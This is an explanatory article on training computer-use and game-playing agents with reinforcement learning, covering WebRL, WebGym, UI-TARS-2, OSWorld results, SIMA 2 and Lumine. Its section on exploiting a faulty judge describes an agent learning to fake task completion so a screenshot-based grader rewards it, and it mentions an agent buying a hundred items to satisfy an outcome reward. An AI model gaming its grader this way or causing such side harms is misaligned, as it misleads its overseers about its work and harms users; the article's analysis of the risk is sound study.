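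The team trained the model by writing difficult tasks, letting it attempt them, and rewarding it for finishing correctly and efficiently. They did not tell it which tool to use when. Sun said they could train the model to do better on any task whose result they could grade. Like the agents of 2017, the model learned from outcomes.

The 2017 paper concluded that the gap between agents and people "remains large", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. Asked what had changed since then, Chu said the scale of training had, and guessed that it had grown by "like 100,000x or something". The guess covers computing power and training data for pretraining and reinforcement learning combined, so it does not mean that agents got 100,000 times as much practice using computers. Fulford said the reinforcement learning data was minuscule compared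 with the pretraining data.

Chu also said that a model must already be able to do a basic version of the task before reinforcement learning can work. The team had spent two or three years reaching that point, mostly by improving how well the model reasoned about a page and recognised what was on it. Much of the extra scale since 2017 therefore went into producing a better starting policy.

Collecting training experience was still hard. Chu said there were perhaps thousands of virtual machines, while Sun described hundreds of thousands running at once, all visiting the internet. Websites went down or limited the traffic, and training sometimes failed.

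### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes each action as a string of tokens, so the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Making "click element 12" more likely in a given situation means making each of its tokens more likely in that situation.

The basic rule for doing this is the policy gradient. After several attempts at a task, it changes the network's weights θ in proportion to

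$$\sum_i (R_i - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

R is the reward for attempt i, and b is a baseline, for example the average reward over all the attempts. The term with ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more likely in situation s. The rule makes all the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt did better than the baseline, and less likely if it did worse.

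Suppose an agent tries eight times to forward Bob's message to Alice, and succeeds twice. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25.

| Attempts | What the agent did | Reward | Weight (reward − 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opened the message, clicked "Forward", typed Alice's address, clicked "Send" | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | The same, but typed the wrong address | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Opened the message and clicked "Reply" | 0 | −0.25 |

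All eight attempts began by opening the message, so the total weight on that action is 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, and its probability does not change. "Forward" gets 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1, and "Reply" gets −1. Typing Alice's address gets +1.5, and typing the wrong one gets −0.5. Comparing the attempts was enough to identify the faulty actions, without anyone labelling individual clicks.

If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds with probability p fails all eight attempts with probability (1 − p)⁸. That is 67% for a model that succeeds 4.8% of the time and 16% for one that succeeds 20.6% of the time. For the random agent that needs about 200 million attempts to forward one email, it is practically 100%.

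Two versions of this rule are common in training language-model agents. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task, as in the example, and usually also divides by how much the rewards vary within the group. PPO, which trained OpenAI Five, uses a second network's forecast of the return at each step as its baseline. The difference between the result and the forecast is the advantage, A. PPO then maximises

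$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

where ρ compares the action's new probability with its probability before the update, and clip keeps that ratio between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a good action that had a probability of 25% earns no further benefit once it reaches 30%. The limit stops one lucky attempt from changing the model too much.

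### WebRL

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the clearest early test on websites. It trained freely available language models on the WebArena websites and tested them on 165 checked tasks. The model received the code of the current page and a list of its earlier actions. The shortest solutions averaged about ten steps.

| Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights | Success rate |
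|---|---|
| Prompting only | 4.8% |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 20.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks (DigiRL) | 30.3% |
| Imitation, then WebRL | 42.4% |

Qi and colleagues describe the result as a rise from 4.8% to 42.4%, but reinforcement learning began at 20.6%, after the model had learned to imitate demonstrations for about 1,000 tasks. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for 22 of the 38 percentage points gained. GPT-4-Turbo scored 17.6% with a simple prompt. A 70-billion-weight version of Llama rose from 23.0% after imitation to 49.1% after WebRL.

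WebRL trains in phases, each with newly written tasks. A language model bases these tasks on instructions that the agent failed in the previous phase. One new instruction restated the original request without its ambiguity, and practising it helped the agent complete the original. Others were more complicated. A network then predicts the agent's chance of success on each new task, and the researchers keep those with predictions between 0.05 and 0.75, because tasks that an agent always fails or always completes would give every attempt a weight of zero. Finally, people remove the instructions that are plainly impossible.

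The newly written tasks had no program to check them, so the researchers trained another language model as a judge. It receives the instruction, the agent's actions and the code of the final page, and the reward is 1 if the judge gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO". They trained it on attempts at tasks that did have a checking program. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 71% to 73% for judges based on GPT-4.

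One reward at the end says little about each of ten steps, so WebRL estimates an advantage for every step by averaging two comparisons:

$$A_t = \tfrac12\big(V_{t+1} - V_t\big) + \tfrac12\big(R - V_t\big)$$

V is the forecast chance of success at each step, and R is the final reward, which replaces the next forecast at the last step. Suppose a click raises the forecast from 0.3 to 0.5. If the attempt succeeds, the click's advantage is 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45. If the agent later makes a mistake and fails, the advantage is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. A good click in a failed attempt therefore gets a slight penalty instead of a large one.

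The researchers also had to stop the model from forgetting old tasks as it practised new ones. As AlphaStar's and VPT's developers had done, they penalised the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, in this case the policy at the end of the previous phase. The weight on each action becomes

$$A - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}$$

where π_ref is the earlier policy and β sets the strength of the limit. Take A = 0.45 and β = 0.5, and an action that had a probability of 20%. By the time training has doubled this to 40%, the weight has fallen from 0.45 to 0.10, and it reaches zero at about 49%. With β as low as 0.01, the model fitted itself too closely to the latest tasks and its performance fell.

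Replaying old successes also helped. The best ones to replay were moderately familiar, with the model giving the action a probability between 50% and 95%. Replaying only actions with a probability below 50% lowered the success rate after the first phase from 31.5% to 23.0%. Without any replay, performance deteriorated as training went on.

Reinforcement learning changed how the WebRL agent behaved after an error. Models trained only by imitation tended to get stuck, for example by scrolling down repeatedly because scrolling is common in demonstrations. When the WebRL agent found nothing for "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance", it shortened the search to "Pharmacy near CMU".

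Later projects also used imitation before reinforcement learning. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents directly on rewards for success or failure, and its comparison of different starting points again showed that it was important to start with behavioural cloning. *OpenWebRL* (2026) took a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images) with only 4 billion weights, trained it on attempts recorded from a stronger model, and then trained it further with GRPO on live websites.

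### WebGym and unfamiliar websites

WebRL trained and tested its agents on the same five websites. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov et al., 2026) tested whether training carries over to websites an agent has never visited. It used 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 real websites and 1,167 test tasks, each from a different website that did not appear in training.

The tasks came from ten existing collections. For each task, GPT-4o listed the facts that a correct answer must contain, and the researchers used these lists to make easier versions of hard tasks. One task asks for an upcoming concert by a winner of the Chopin piano competition, with details of the pianist and the event. Its list has nine facts in three groups: two about which concerts qualify, three about the pianist and four about the concert. The researchers made five easier tasks from this one by dropping one or two of the groups.

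GPT-4o also served as the judge. It picked out the screenshots that contained evidence, checked every fact on the list, and gave a reward of 1 only if all were correct. On 80 attempts that people had also marked, the lists made GPT-4o more accurate but also stricter, so it rejected more attempts that people had accepted. Bai and colleagues preferred wasting some successful attempts to rewarding failures, which would teach the agent mistakes.

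Their learning rule was simpler than WebRL's because it had no baseline. Successes got a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0. In the email example, opening the message would get +2 instead of 0, and nothing would directly discourage clicking "Reply". The researchers expected a baseline to improve the results, but left it out because training was more stable without it. They also skipped any step that left the screen unchanged, even in successful attempts, because the untrained model often repeated a useless click.

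Training raised the success rate of the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on unfamiliar websites from 26.2% to 42.9%. GPT-4o scored 27.1%, and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 of the tasks.

Variety in the training tasks mattered more than difficulty. When the researchers removed half of the subject areas from training, the best score fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. Training only on easy tasks gave 36.9%, against 34.5% for a mixture weighted towards hard ones, because the easy tasks covered far more websites. Sampling evenly from all the tasks gave 38.2%. Allowing fewer steps per attempt (10, 20 or 30, depending on difficulty, instead of 15, 30 or 45) then raised the score to 42.9%. The researchers suggest that the shorter limit favoured attempts that succeeded directly over roundabout ones.

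Practice on the web is still far slower than in an Atari emulator. With 128 processor cores and 24 high-end graphics processors, WebGym's software collected 1,800 attempts of about 13 steps each in half an hour. That is around 13 steps a second for the whole system, four to five times as fast as the usual method, which makes all the browsers wait for the slowest one.

### UI-TARS-2

ByteDance trained one model, UI-TARS-2, to operate desktops, phones, websites and simple games. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a long stage of imitation before any reinforcement learning. People thought aloud while they used their own computers, and software matched the recorded speech to their clicks.

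ByteDance also collected demonstrations in which the current model proposed each action and a person accepted it or entered a better one. The recordings therefore include situations that the model's own behaviour leads to, which addresses the main weakness of behavioural cloning.

ByteDance ran reinforcement learning on several thousand virtual machines with Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and used separate browsers for the games. It tried both PPO and GRPO, and PPO produced higher and steadier rewards. At first, PPO's value network, which predicts rewards, tended to predict low rewards where the actual ones were high. ByteDance fixed this by training the value network on a frozen copy of the model before using its predictions for updates.

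They trained separate copies of the model for finding information, general web tasks and games, because the tasks differed too much in length and in the actions they needed to train one model on everything at once. They then merged the copies by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The merged model did almost as well in each area as the copy trained for it.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
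|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (tasks on real websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Average score on 15 browser games, with people at 100 | 44.3 | 59.8 |

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps on a simulated phone, and it changes details such as names and dates between attempts. OpenAI's computer-using model scored 52.5% on it in the same comparison. Most of ByteDance's practice tasks were in a browser, so the gains on desktops and phones suggest that some of what the model learned applies outside browsers.

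The gains from reinforcement learning were smaller than WebRL's, probably because the model was much stronger beforehand. They also varied by game. The score fell from 84.9 to 63.9 on Gem-11, where people averaged 187, and rose from 0 to 0.7 on Free-the-key, compared with 5.5 for people.

During training, the model came to write less reasoning before each action on interface tasks and to need fewer steps for general web tasks. Each round still took about 4 seconds. ByteDance cut this to 2.5 seconds by storing the model's numbers less precisely, which lowered its OSWorld score by three points.

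### Judging whether a desktop task is done

Desktop programs rarely report task completion in a form that software can read, so someone has to write a checking script for each task. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) avoided this in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* by having a vision-language model judge whether the task was complete from the instruction and the final screenshot.

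Such a judge makes two kinds of mistake. It rejects some real successes, at a rate e₊, and accepts some failures, at a rate e₋. If the judge's verdict is r̃ (1 or 0), the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

Suppose the judge rejects 10% of successes and accepts 20% of failures. The denominator is then 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so an accepted attempt gets a reward of (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. The average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for a real success and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for a real failure. Rewards are therefore correct on average, although individual ones are still wrong. The formula works only if the denominator is above zero, which means the judge must do better than guessing.

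Sumyk and Kosovan measured the two error rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with correct labels on a third of their 7,560 tasks, which they had set aside. They then trained an earlier UI-TARS model with PPO, using either the raw or the corrected rewards. They trained a separate model for each operating system and one model for all three.

| Success rate | macOS | Windows | Linux (OSWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
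| Before reinforcement learning | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One shared model, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One shared model, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate models, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate models, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even the uncorrected judge was useful, since every trained model beat the starting one. It is harder to explain why the correction helped. Within one operating system, the formula applies the same subtraction and the same division to every reward. A baseline cancels the subtraction, and the division only makes every update larger. If the judge accepts three of eight attempts, the raw weights are +0.625 for accepted attempts and −0.375 for rejected ones. The corrected weights are +0.89 and −0.54, which are the raw weights multiplied by 1.43.

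The correction should therefore matter most for the shared model, because the judge's error rates differ between systems. But it added only 1.4 to 2.0 points there, compared with up to 8.5 points for the separate models. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that changing the scale of the rewards can affect how stably PPO trains, which may explain much of the gain.

### Exploiting a faulty judge

The correction assumes that the judge errs at a fixed rate. Reinforcement learning can break this assumption, because it makes any rewarded behaviour more common, including behaviour the judge rewards by mistake.

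Suppose a judge receives only the last screenshot. An agent asked to forward Bob's message to Alice could open the "Sent" folder and stop at an older message to her, which looks like a success. If the judge accepts this screen 90% of the time, while honest attempts succeed 25% of the time, the false ending earns more reward and the agent learns to use it more often. Once nearly all attempts use the false ending, the average reward is about 0.9. An honest attempt then has an average weight of 0.25 − 0.9 = −0.65, so training discourages the correct behaviour.

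The correction formula does not help, because it gives every accepted attempt 1.14, whether or not it really succeeded. A false-acceptance rate of 20% measured before training no longer applies once the agent has found an ending the judge nearly always accepts. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that error rates may shift as the agent improves, and suggest estimating them separately for different kinds of task.

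ByteDance took this risk with UI-TARS-2, which judged its own attempts at general web tasks from the text of the attempt and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labeled by people, its judgments reached an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100, which combines the share of its acceptances that were correct with the share of successes it accepted. It accepted relatively many failures. The developers inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial sign that the model was exploiting them, and scores on outside benchmarks rose along with the rewards.

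The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* explains that a failed attempt often contains many correct steps, so rewarding one by mistake still mostly encourages good actions. This is reasonable for scattered mistakes, but not if the agent has found a wrong ending that the judge reliably accepts. Rising scores on tests with independent checks are better evidence that this did not happen.

A grader that judges the final result correctly can still miss harm the agent caused along the way. Fulford gave the example of an agent that is asked to buy something and buys a hundred options to make sure the user is satisfied. This fulfills the request, so a reward based only on the outcome would not discourage the other 99 purchases.

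### Building tasks with known answers

Some developers reduce their dependence on judges by creating tasks whose results are easier to check. ByteDance had language models write small browser games that expose the score, level and remaining lives, and a short script turns these into a reward. For web research, it started from Wikipedia articles, removed the most revealing details and rewrote the rest as vague clues. The agent has to identify the subject, and a language model compares its reply with the known answer, which is much easier than judging an open-ended task from screenshots.

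Others rebuild the websites themselves. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, stores a real website's responses and replays them during training, as World of Bits did in 2017. It also has a language model write new websites, guided by real sites and basic navigation skills. This produced thousands of environments that behave the same way on every attempt. The project's model, with 8 billion weights, beat freely available models of similar size on several web benchmarks.

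### Progress on OSWorld

OSWorld is the usual test for desktop agents. It has 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu computer, involving files, spreadsheets, creative software and system settings, and scripts check the results. In July 2025 its maintainers released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks AI models. The site gives a human success rate of 72.4%, but that figure comes from the original 2024 study, so people might score higher on the corrected version.

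The companies themselves reported the scores below from October 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. The other scores are the maintainers' results, as reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

| Date | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator model | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | Preview version of the same OpenAI model, 50 steps | 31.3% |
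| September 2025 | UI-TARS-2 | 47.5% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100 steps | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 100 steps | 86.0% |

In the companies' own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly passed the human figure in February 2026 with 72.7%, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March. In the maintainers' results, models using only the screen, without writing code or reading a list of page elements, first passed the human figure in April. One of them, Holo3 from the French company H Company, scored 80.4%. The highest score on the maintainers' list is 90.2%, from an Intelligence Indeed system that also writes code.

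The number of steps allowed makes a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. According to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, the maintainers run the models under consistent settings, so the later rows of the table are easier to compare than the companies' own figures.

It is unclear from these scores how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning. The companies with the strongest models also improved their pretraining, vision and harnesses, and they rarely publish the effect of each change. In ByteDance's comparison, reinforcement learning added 4.5 points on OSWorld.

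### Longer tasks and what still fails

OSWorld 2.0 is a much harder successor with 108 workflows, such as filing an expense claim or filling in a student visa application. People take a median of about 1.6 hours per task. Agents need about 318 actions per task on average, compared with about 30 in the first version. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists a partial score and a stricter one. The partial score is the share of checkpoints an agent reaches, out of an average of 27 per task, and the stricter score counts only tasks in which it reaches every checkpoint.

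| Model | Partial score | Whole tasks completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | Only tasks that run offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Only tasks that run offline, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark |
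| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Run by Meta, the model's developer |

The ranking is unreliable because the conditions differed. Anthropic's run also used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, as a grader, so the problems with learned judges now affect tests as well as training.

Muse Spark 1.3 completed 32.0% of the tasks, and the other 68% contributed about 35 points to its partial score, so it reached about half of the checkpoints on average in the tasks it failed. An incomplete visa application is of little use to the applicant, and a half-finished workflow can be worse than one never started if the agent has already sent something.

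Computer-use agents are getting faster and cheaper. Based on simulated response times, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. Among earlier models, one attempt at all 108 tasks cost about $2,750 with GPT-5.5 and $3,870 with Claude Opus 4.7, or roughly $25 and $36 per task.

OSWorld 2.0 tasks are hard partly because the agent has to combine information from several sources, work out facts that are not shown directly on any screen, respond to changing content, and place things precisely. Agents have also struggled with small controls. In 2025, Fulford said that choosing a date from a calendar was still the hardest task for ChatGPT agent, eight years after World of Bits included calendars among its harder pages.

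Allowing more steps does not always help. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps.

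## SIMA 2 and Lumine 2: real-time control of 3D games

UI-TARS-2 takes between 2.5 and 4 seconds for each round of observation and action. That delay is acceptable on a desktop, where a spreadsheet stays the same until somebody clicks, but in a 3D action game enemies and cars keep moving while the agent chooses an action. Many researchers pause the game to avoid this problem, as in AtariBench and GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 and the Lumine agents, the first of which came from ByteDance, are built on language models small enough to play in real time.

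### A budget of 200 milliseconds

Suppose an agent has to choose an action every 200 milliseconds. In that time, the software has to capture the screen, and the model has to process the image and write its action one token at a time. If capturing the screen and processing the image take 50 milliseconds and the model writes 100 tokens a second, it has time for 15 tokens, which is enough for a short command. A 50-token thought would take half a second, two and a half times the interval between actions, while the game kept running.

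Waiting for the next screenshot adds to the delay. If an enemy raises its sword just after one screenshot, the agent sees the change up to 200 milliseconds later. The model takes another 200 milliseconds, so the agent reacts about 400 milliseconds after the sword went up. A person takes roughly 250 milliseconds for the simpler task of pressing a button when something appears.

Smaller models and shorter replies save time, but both tend to make decisions worse. Developers can also have one reply cover several moments of play, so the model runs less often than the key presses change.

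### What delay costs in a shooting game

ROAR is a shooting game that Wang and colleagues built to measure how much slow decisions hurt performance. In its single-player level, the agent has five minutes to collect coins while gun turrets fire at it. One version waits for every decision. The real-time versions advance one step every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and the character does nothing on any step for which the model has not returned an action in time. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. Scores run from 0 to 1.

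| Player | Typical response time | Game waits | Step every 250 ms | Step every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 0.3 s | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.5 (27 billion weights) | 0.2 s | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Hand-written program | almost none | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game waited for each decision, but it lost about three quarters of its score when the game took a step every 250 milliseconds. Gemini needed 3.2 seconds per decision, so it could make about 93 decisions in five minutes, while the game took 1,200 steps. Qwen usually answered within a single 250-millisecond step and kept most of its score, so it beat Gemini. When the game took a step every 40 milliseconds, Qwen lost more than half of its score, and the two did about equally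 well. The hand-written, rule-based program beat every model at both real-time speeds.

Across all of ROAR's levels, Gemini hit a target with 82% of its shots when the game waited and 23% at the faster speed, because the target had often moved by the time Gemini fired. In matches between models, the weakest ones held their scores or improved slightly because their stronger opponents played much worse.

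Wang and colleagues also tried a ReAct-style harness with a memory and several steps of reasoning. It helped Gemini when the game paused for its responses, but raised its typical response time to 5.9 seconds. At 40 milliseconds, Gemini did better without the harness. A 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen still benefited at 250 milliseconds, because it responded in only about 0.2 seconds with the harness.

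ROAR penalizes slow models because each action lasts a single step, so a character told to walk forward stops until the next reply arrives. A harness that kept the character walking would probably narrow the gap. The models also had no practice at the game, and newer ones have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

### SIMA 2: a Gemini model with a keyboard and mouse

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that follows instructions in many 3D games. Google DeepMind built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small member of the Gemini family. The agent receives video frames and the user's request, but no internal game data. It replies with text in a fixed format, which software converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. The reply can also contain private reasoning or a message to the user.

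SIMA 1, the predecessor of SIMA 2, learned language from scratch, so it understood only the vocabulary in its game recordings and followed short commands such as "Go to the campfire". SIMA 2 has Gemini's knowledge of language. When told to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasons that this means the red house and walks there. It also follows requests in French or Mandarin, although its game training was in English, and a user can draw a tree to have the agent find one and chop it down.

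Most of the game training was behavioural cloning on recordings of people playing in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. Some players described their own recordings afterwards. These descriptions may not match what the players were trying to do at the time, so in other sessions one person gave live instructions while another played. The instructions then came before the actions, as they do when somebody uses the agent.

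These recordings contain no reasoning or conversation. For a fairly small number of good examples, the researchers had a larger Gemini model write thoughts and dialogue to match the actions. They included moments with no key presses so the agent would learn to stand still once it finished. They also mixed Gemini's ordinary training data into the game data and found this crucial for preserving the model's original abilities.

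After the cloning, the researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning. Each practice task combined a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a program that checks the result. The agent earned a reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about its surroundings, and some tasks gave extra rewards for following instructions closely. People suggested many of the tasks after exploring from random points in the games. The researchers removed tasks that a person could not finish in the time allowed.

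In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced players. The players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and did better without the limits. They lost time by not paying attention at the start and through connection delays. SIMA 2 was still clearly behind people in combat and gathering resources.

### Unseen worlds and self-improvement

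The researchers kept several games out of training, including ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village. ASKA came out in 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contained much less about it than about Minecraft, another test game. The researchers also tested the agent in photorealistic worlds that Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model, generates from a description or an image and updates as the player moves.

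SIMA 2 could carry out substantial tasks in these environments by reasoning about what to do. The evidence is stronger for ASKA and Minecraft, where tasks had automatic checks and new players attempted the same tasks for comparison. The trials in Genie 3 worlds and in The Gunk, a story-driven adventure game, were demonstrations without a success rate.

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new world without further recordings of people. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. SIMA 2 learned new skills this way in an environment it had not trained on. This addresses a problem that had limited Universe, where someone had to obtain a reward from each game separately. However, the scoring model is itself learned, so SIMA 2 could learn to reach outcomes that the model wrongly accepts, as a computer-use agent could.

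### Lumine: six moments of play in one reply

*Lumine* (2025) presents an agent that ByteDance researchers built on Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on Genshin Impact, a large role-playing game in which the player explores, fights, solves puzzles and talks to characters.

Most computer-use agents choose a point on the screen, and the cursor jumps there. That works for clicking a button, but in a 3D game the mouse turns the camera, so the agent has to control how far and in which direction the mouse moves. Holding a key can also do something different from tapping it. Lumine therefore outputs relative mouse movements and specifies which keys are down from moment to moment.

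The model receives five screenshots a second and outputs 30 steps of actions a second. Each reply therefore covers 200 milliseconds, divided into six steps of about 33 milliseconds. A reply might turn the camera slightly to the left, hold the forward key through all six steps and press jump in the third. This technique, called action chunking, gives fine control of the keys while the model runs only five times a second.

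The researchers reduced the total delay by a factor of 25.3. If the finished agent just meets its 200-millisecond limit, the original version would have taken about five seconds. Lumine also saves time by reasoning in text only when it seems necessary, whereas a ReAct agent can stop to reason before every action.

Training had three stages, all of them imitation:

1. The model copied the actions in 1,731 hours of human play, to learn basic control.
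2. It trained on 200 hours of play matched with instructions, to connect words to actions.
3. It trained on 15 hours of play with written reasoning, to learn when to think and what to think about.

During the first stage, Lumine learned to interact with objects, then to fight and use menus, and later to navigate and use the game's special rules. After the second stage, it succeeded at more than 80% of short tasks lasting from ten seconds to several minutes.

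After training, Lumine completed the opening storyline of Genshin Impact, which takes people about five hours. The reasoning examples covered only the first hour of that story, though the first stage of training had included recordings of the rest. Lumine then reached a region of the game missing from its training data and completed a one-hour mission there. Without further training, it also finished the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which lasts about five hours, and a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves.

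### Lumine 2: 134 games and a two-speed memory

*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes a successor that can finish big-budget commercial games. Its developers, led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, trained it on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, and trained on 256 data-centre graphics processors. The finished agent again receives a screenshot and acts every 200 milliseconds.

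At five screenshots a second, 23.7 hours of play produces about 427,000 images, far more than the model can process at each decision. Lumine 2 therefore keeps two records. One holds the last 24 seconds, or about 120 screenshots, compared with at most 20 steps (four seconds) in the first Lumine. The other holds the agent's reasoning from the past several minutes, which takes up much less space than images. The shorter record helps the agent do things like dodge an attack, and the longer one helps it remember what it was doing before a fight began.

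A custom system called SASH keeps both records available however long the session lasts. The agent runs on one consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 5090, which also renders the game at the same time. Faisal reports that the model uses 14.1 gigabytes of the card's memory.

| Game | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk 2077 | Main story finished | 23.7 hours |
| Marvel's Spider-Man 2 | Main story finished | About 23 hours |
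| Genshin Impact | Opening storyline finished from a new account | 14.3 hours |
| World of Warcraft | Character raised to level 31 | 21 hours |

The average player takes about 27.3 hours to finish the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, though few try to finish it quickly. Lumine 2 also finished the story of the game's expansion, Phantom Liberty, which was not in its training data. The agent had already trained on the controls and combat in the base game, and Qwen's pretraining data may have described the expansion's plot, so this is an easier test than an unfamiliar game would be. Lumine 2 also made hours of progress in unseen games such as Phantom Blade Zero.

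According to Faisal, the developers tested 35 games, 14 of them unseen, but did not publish per-game success rates or retry counts. The completion times therefore show that Lumine 2 can finish these stories, but not how reliably. In *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, an article for the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, Kaneko (2026) writes that the agent's performance varies from game to game and that it is rather clumsy at times.

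*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to imitate play on a still larger scale, using 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. After further training on a game it had not met before, the model had a success rate up to 52% higher than that of a model trained from scratch. This gain is relative, so it would raise a success rate of 20% to about 30%.

### Memory as the new limit

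Zou reports that low-level control is no longer Lumine 2's main bottleneck. Its recurring failures were in memory and in-context learning, meaning adapting to a game while playing it, without changing the weights. For example, an agent might need to recall a room it passed an hour ago, or learn from two defeats that a particular enemy always attacks twice.

The design of the memory makes this plausible. A fact from an hour ago has dropped out of both records unless a later thought repeated it. Modern story games show the current objective on the screen, often with a marker pointing to it, which probably helps explain how an agent with a few minutes of memory can finish a 24-hour story. Pokémon Red doesn't show such reminders, and language models playing games in that series needed harnesses that kept notes.

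The conclusion applies to an agent trained to imitate thousands of hours of recorded key presses. ROAR's models had no such training, and they were slow and inaccurate. SIMA 2 was also trained on recorded play but still lagged behind people in combat. A studio that wants to test an unreleased game may have no recordings. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* describes an agent for this case that uses existing models and reads the game's internal data, but concedes that Lumine is better suited to games with fast combat.

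### Apprentice: programs as teachers

Cloning can use demonstrations from programs instead of human players. For *APPRENTICE*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate program to play each of nine browser games, such as Pac-Man and Temple Run 2. These programs read the exact positions of objects from the game's data instead of interpreting the picture. They succeeded in 93% of attempts, compared with 16% for a large vision-language model. The researchers then used 1,125 successful episodes from the programs to train a single small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to play all nine games from screenshots with a keyboard and mouse.

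A simple form of cloning would have taught the model the wrong lesson. In 93.2% of the recorded steps, the expert program changed nothing, for instance while the runner in Temple Run 2 approached a trap. A model that never pressed a key would match the expert on all those steps and still lose the game. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave each step a weight

$$w_t = \max\{w_{\min},\ \gamma^{\,i},\ \gamma^{\,m-i}\}$$

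where i is the number of steps since the last key press or other input, m is the number of steps from that input to the next, γ is a number below 1 and w_min is a minimum weight. Suppose γ is 0.8 and ten steps separate two key presses. The step just before the second press gets a weight of 0.8, while the one in the middle gets about 0.33. The model therefore learns most from the moments around a press, where timing matters.

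The researchers also trained the model to write its action before its explanation. The explanations improved learning on average. During play, the researchers stop the model as soon as it has written the action, so the explanations add no delay.

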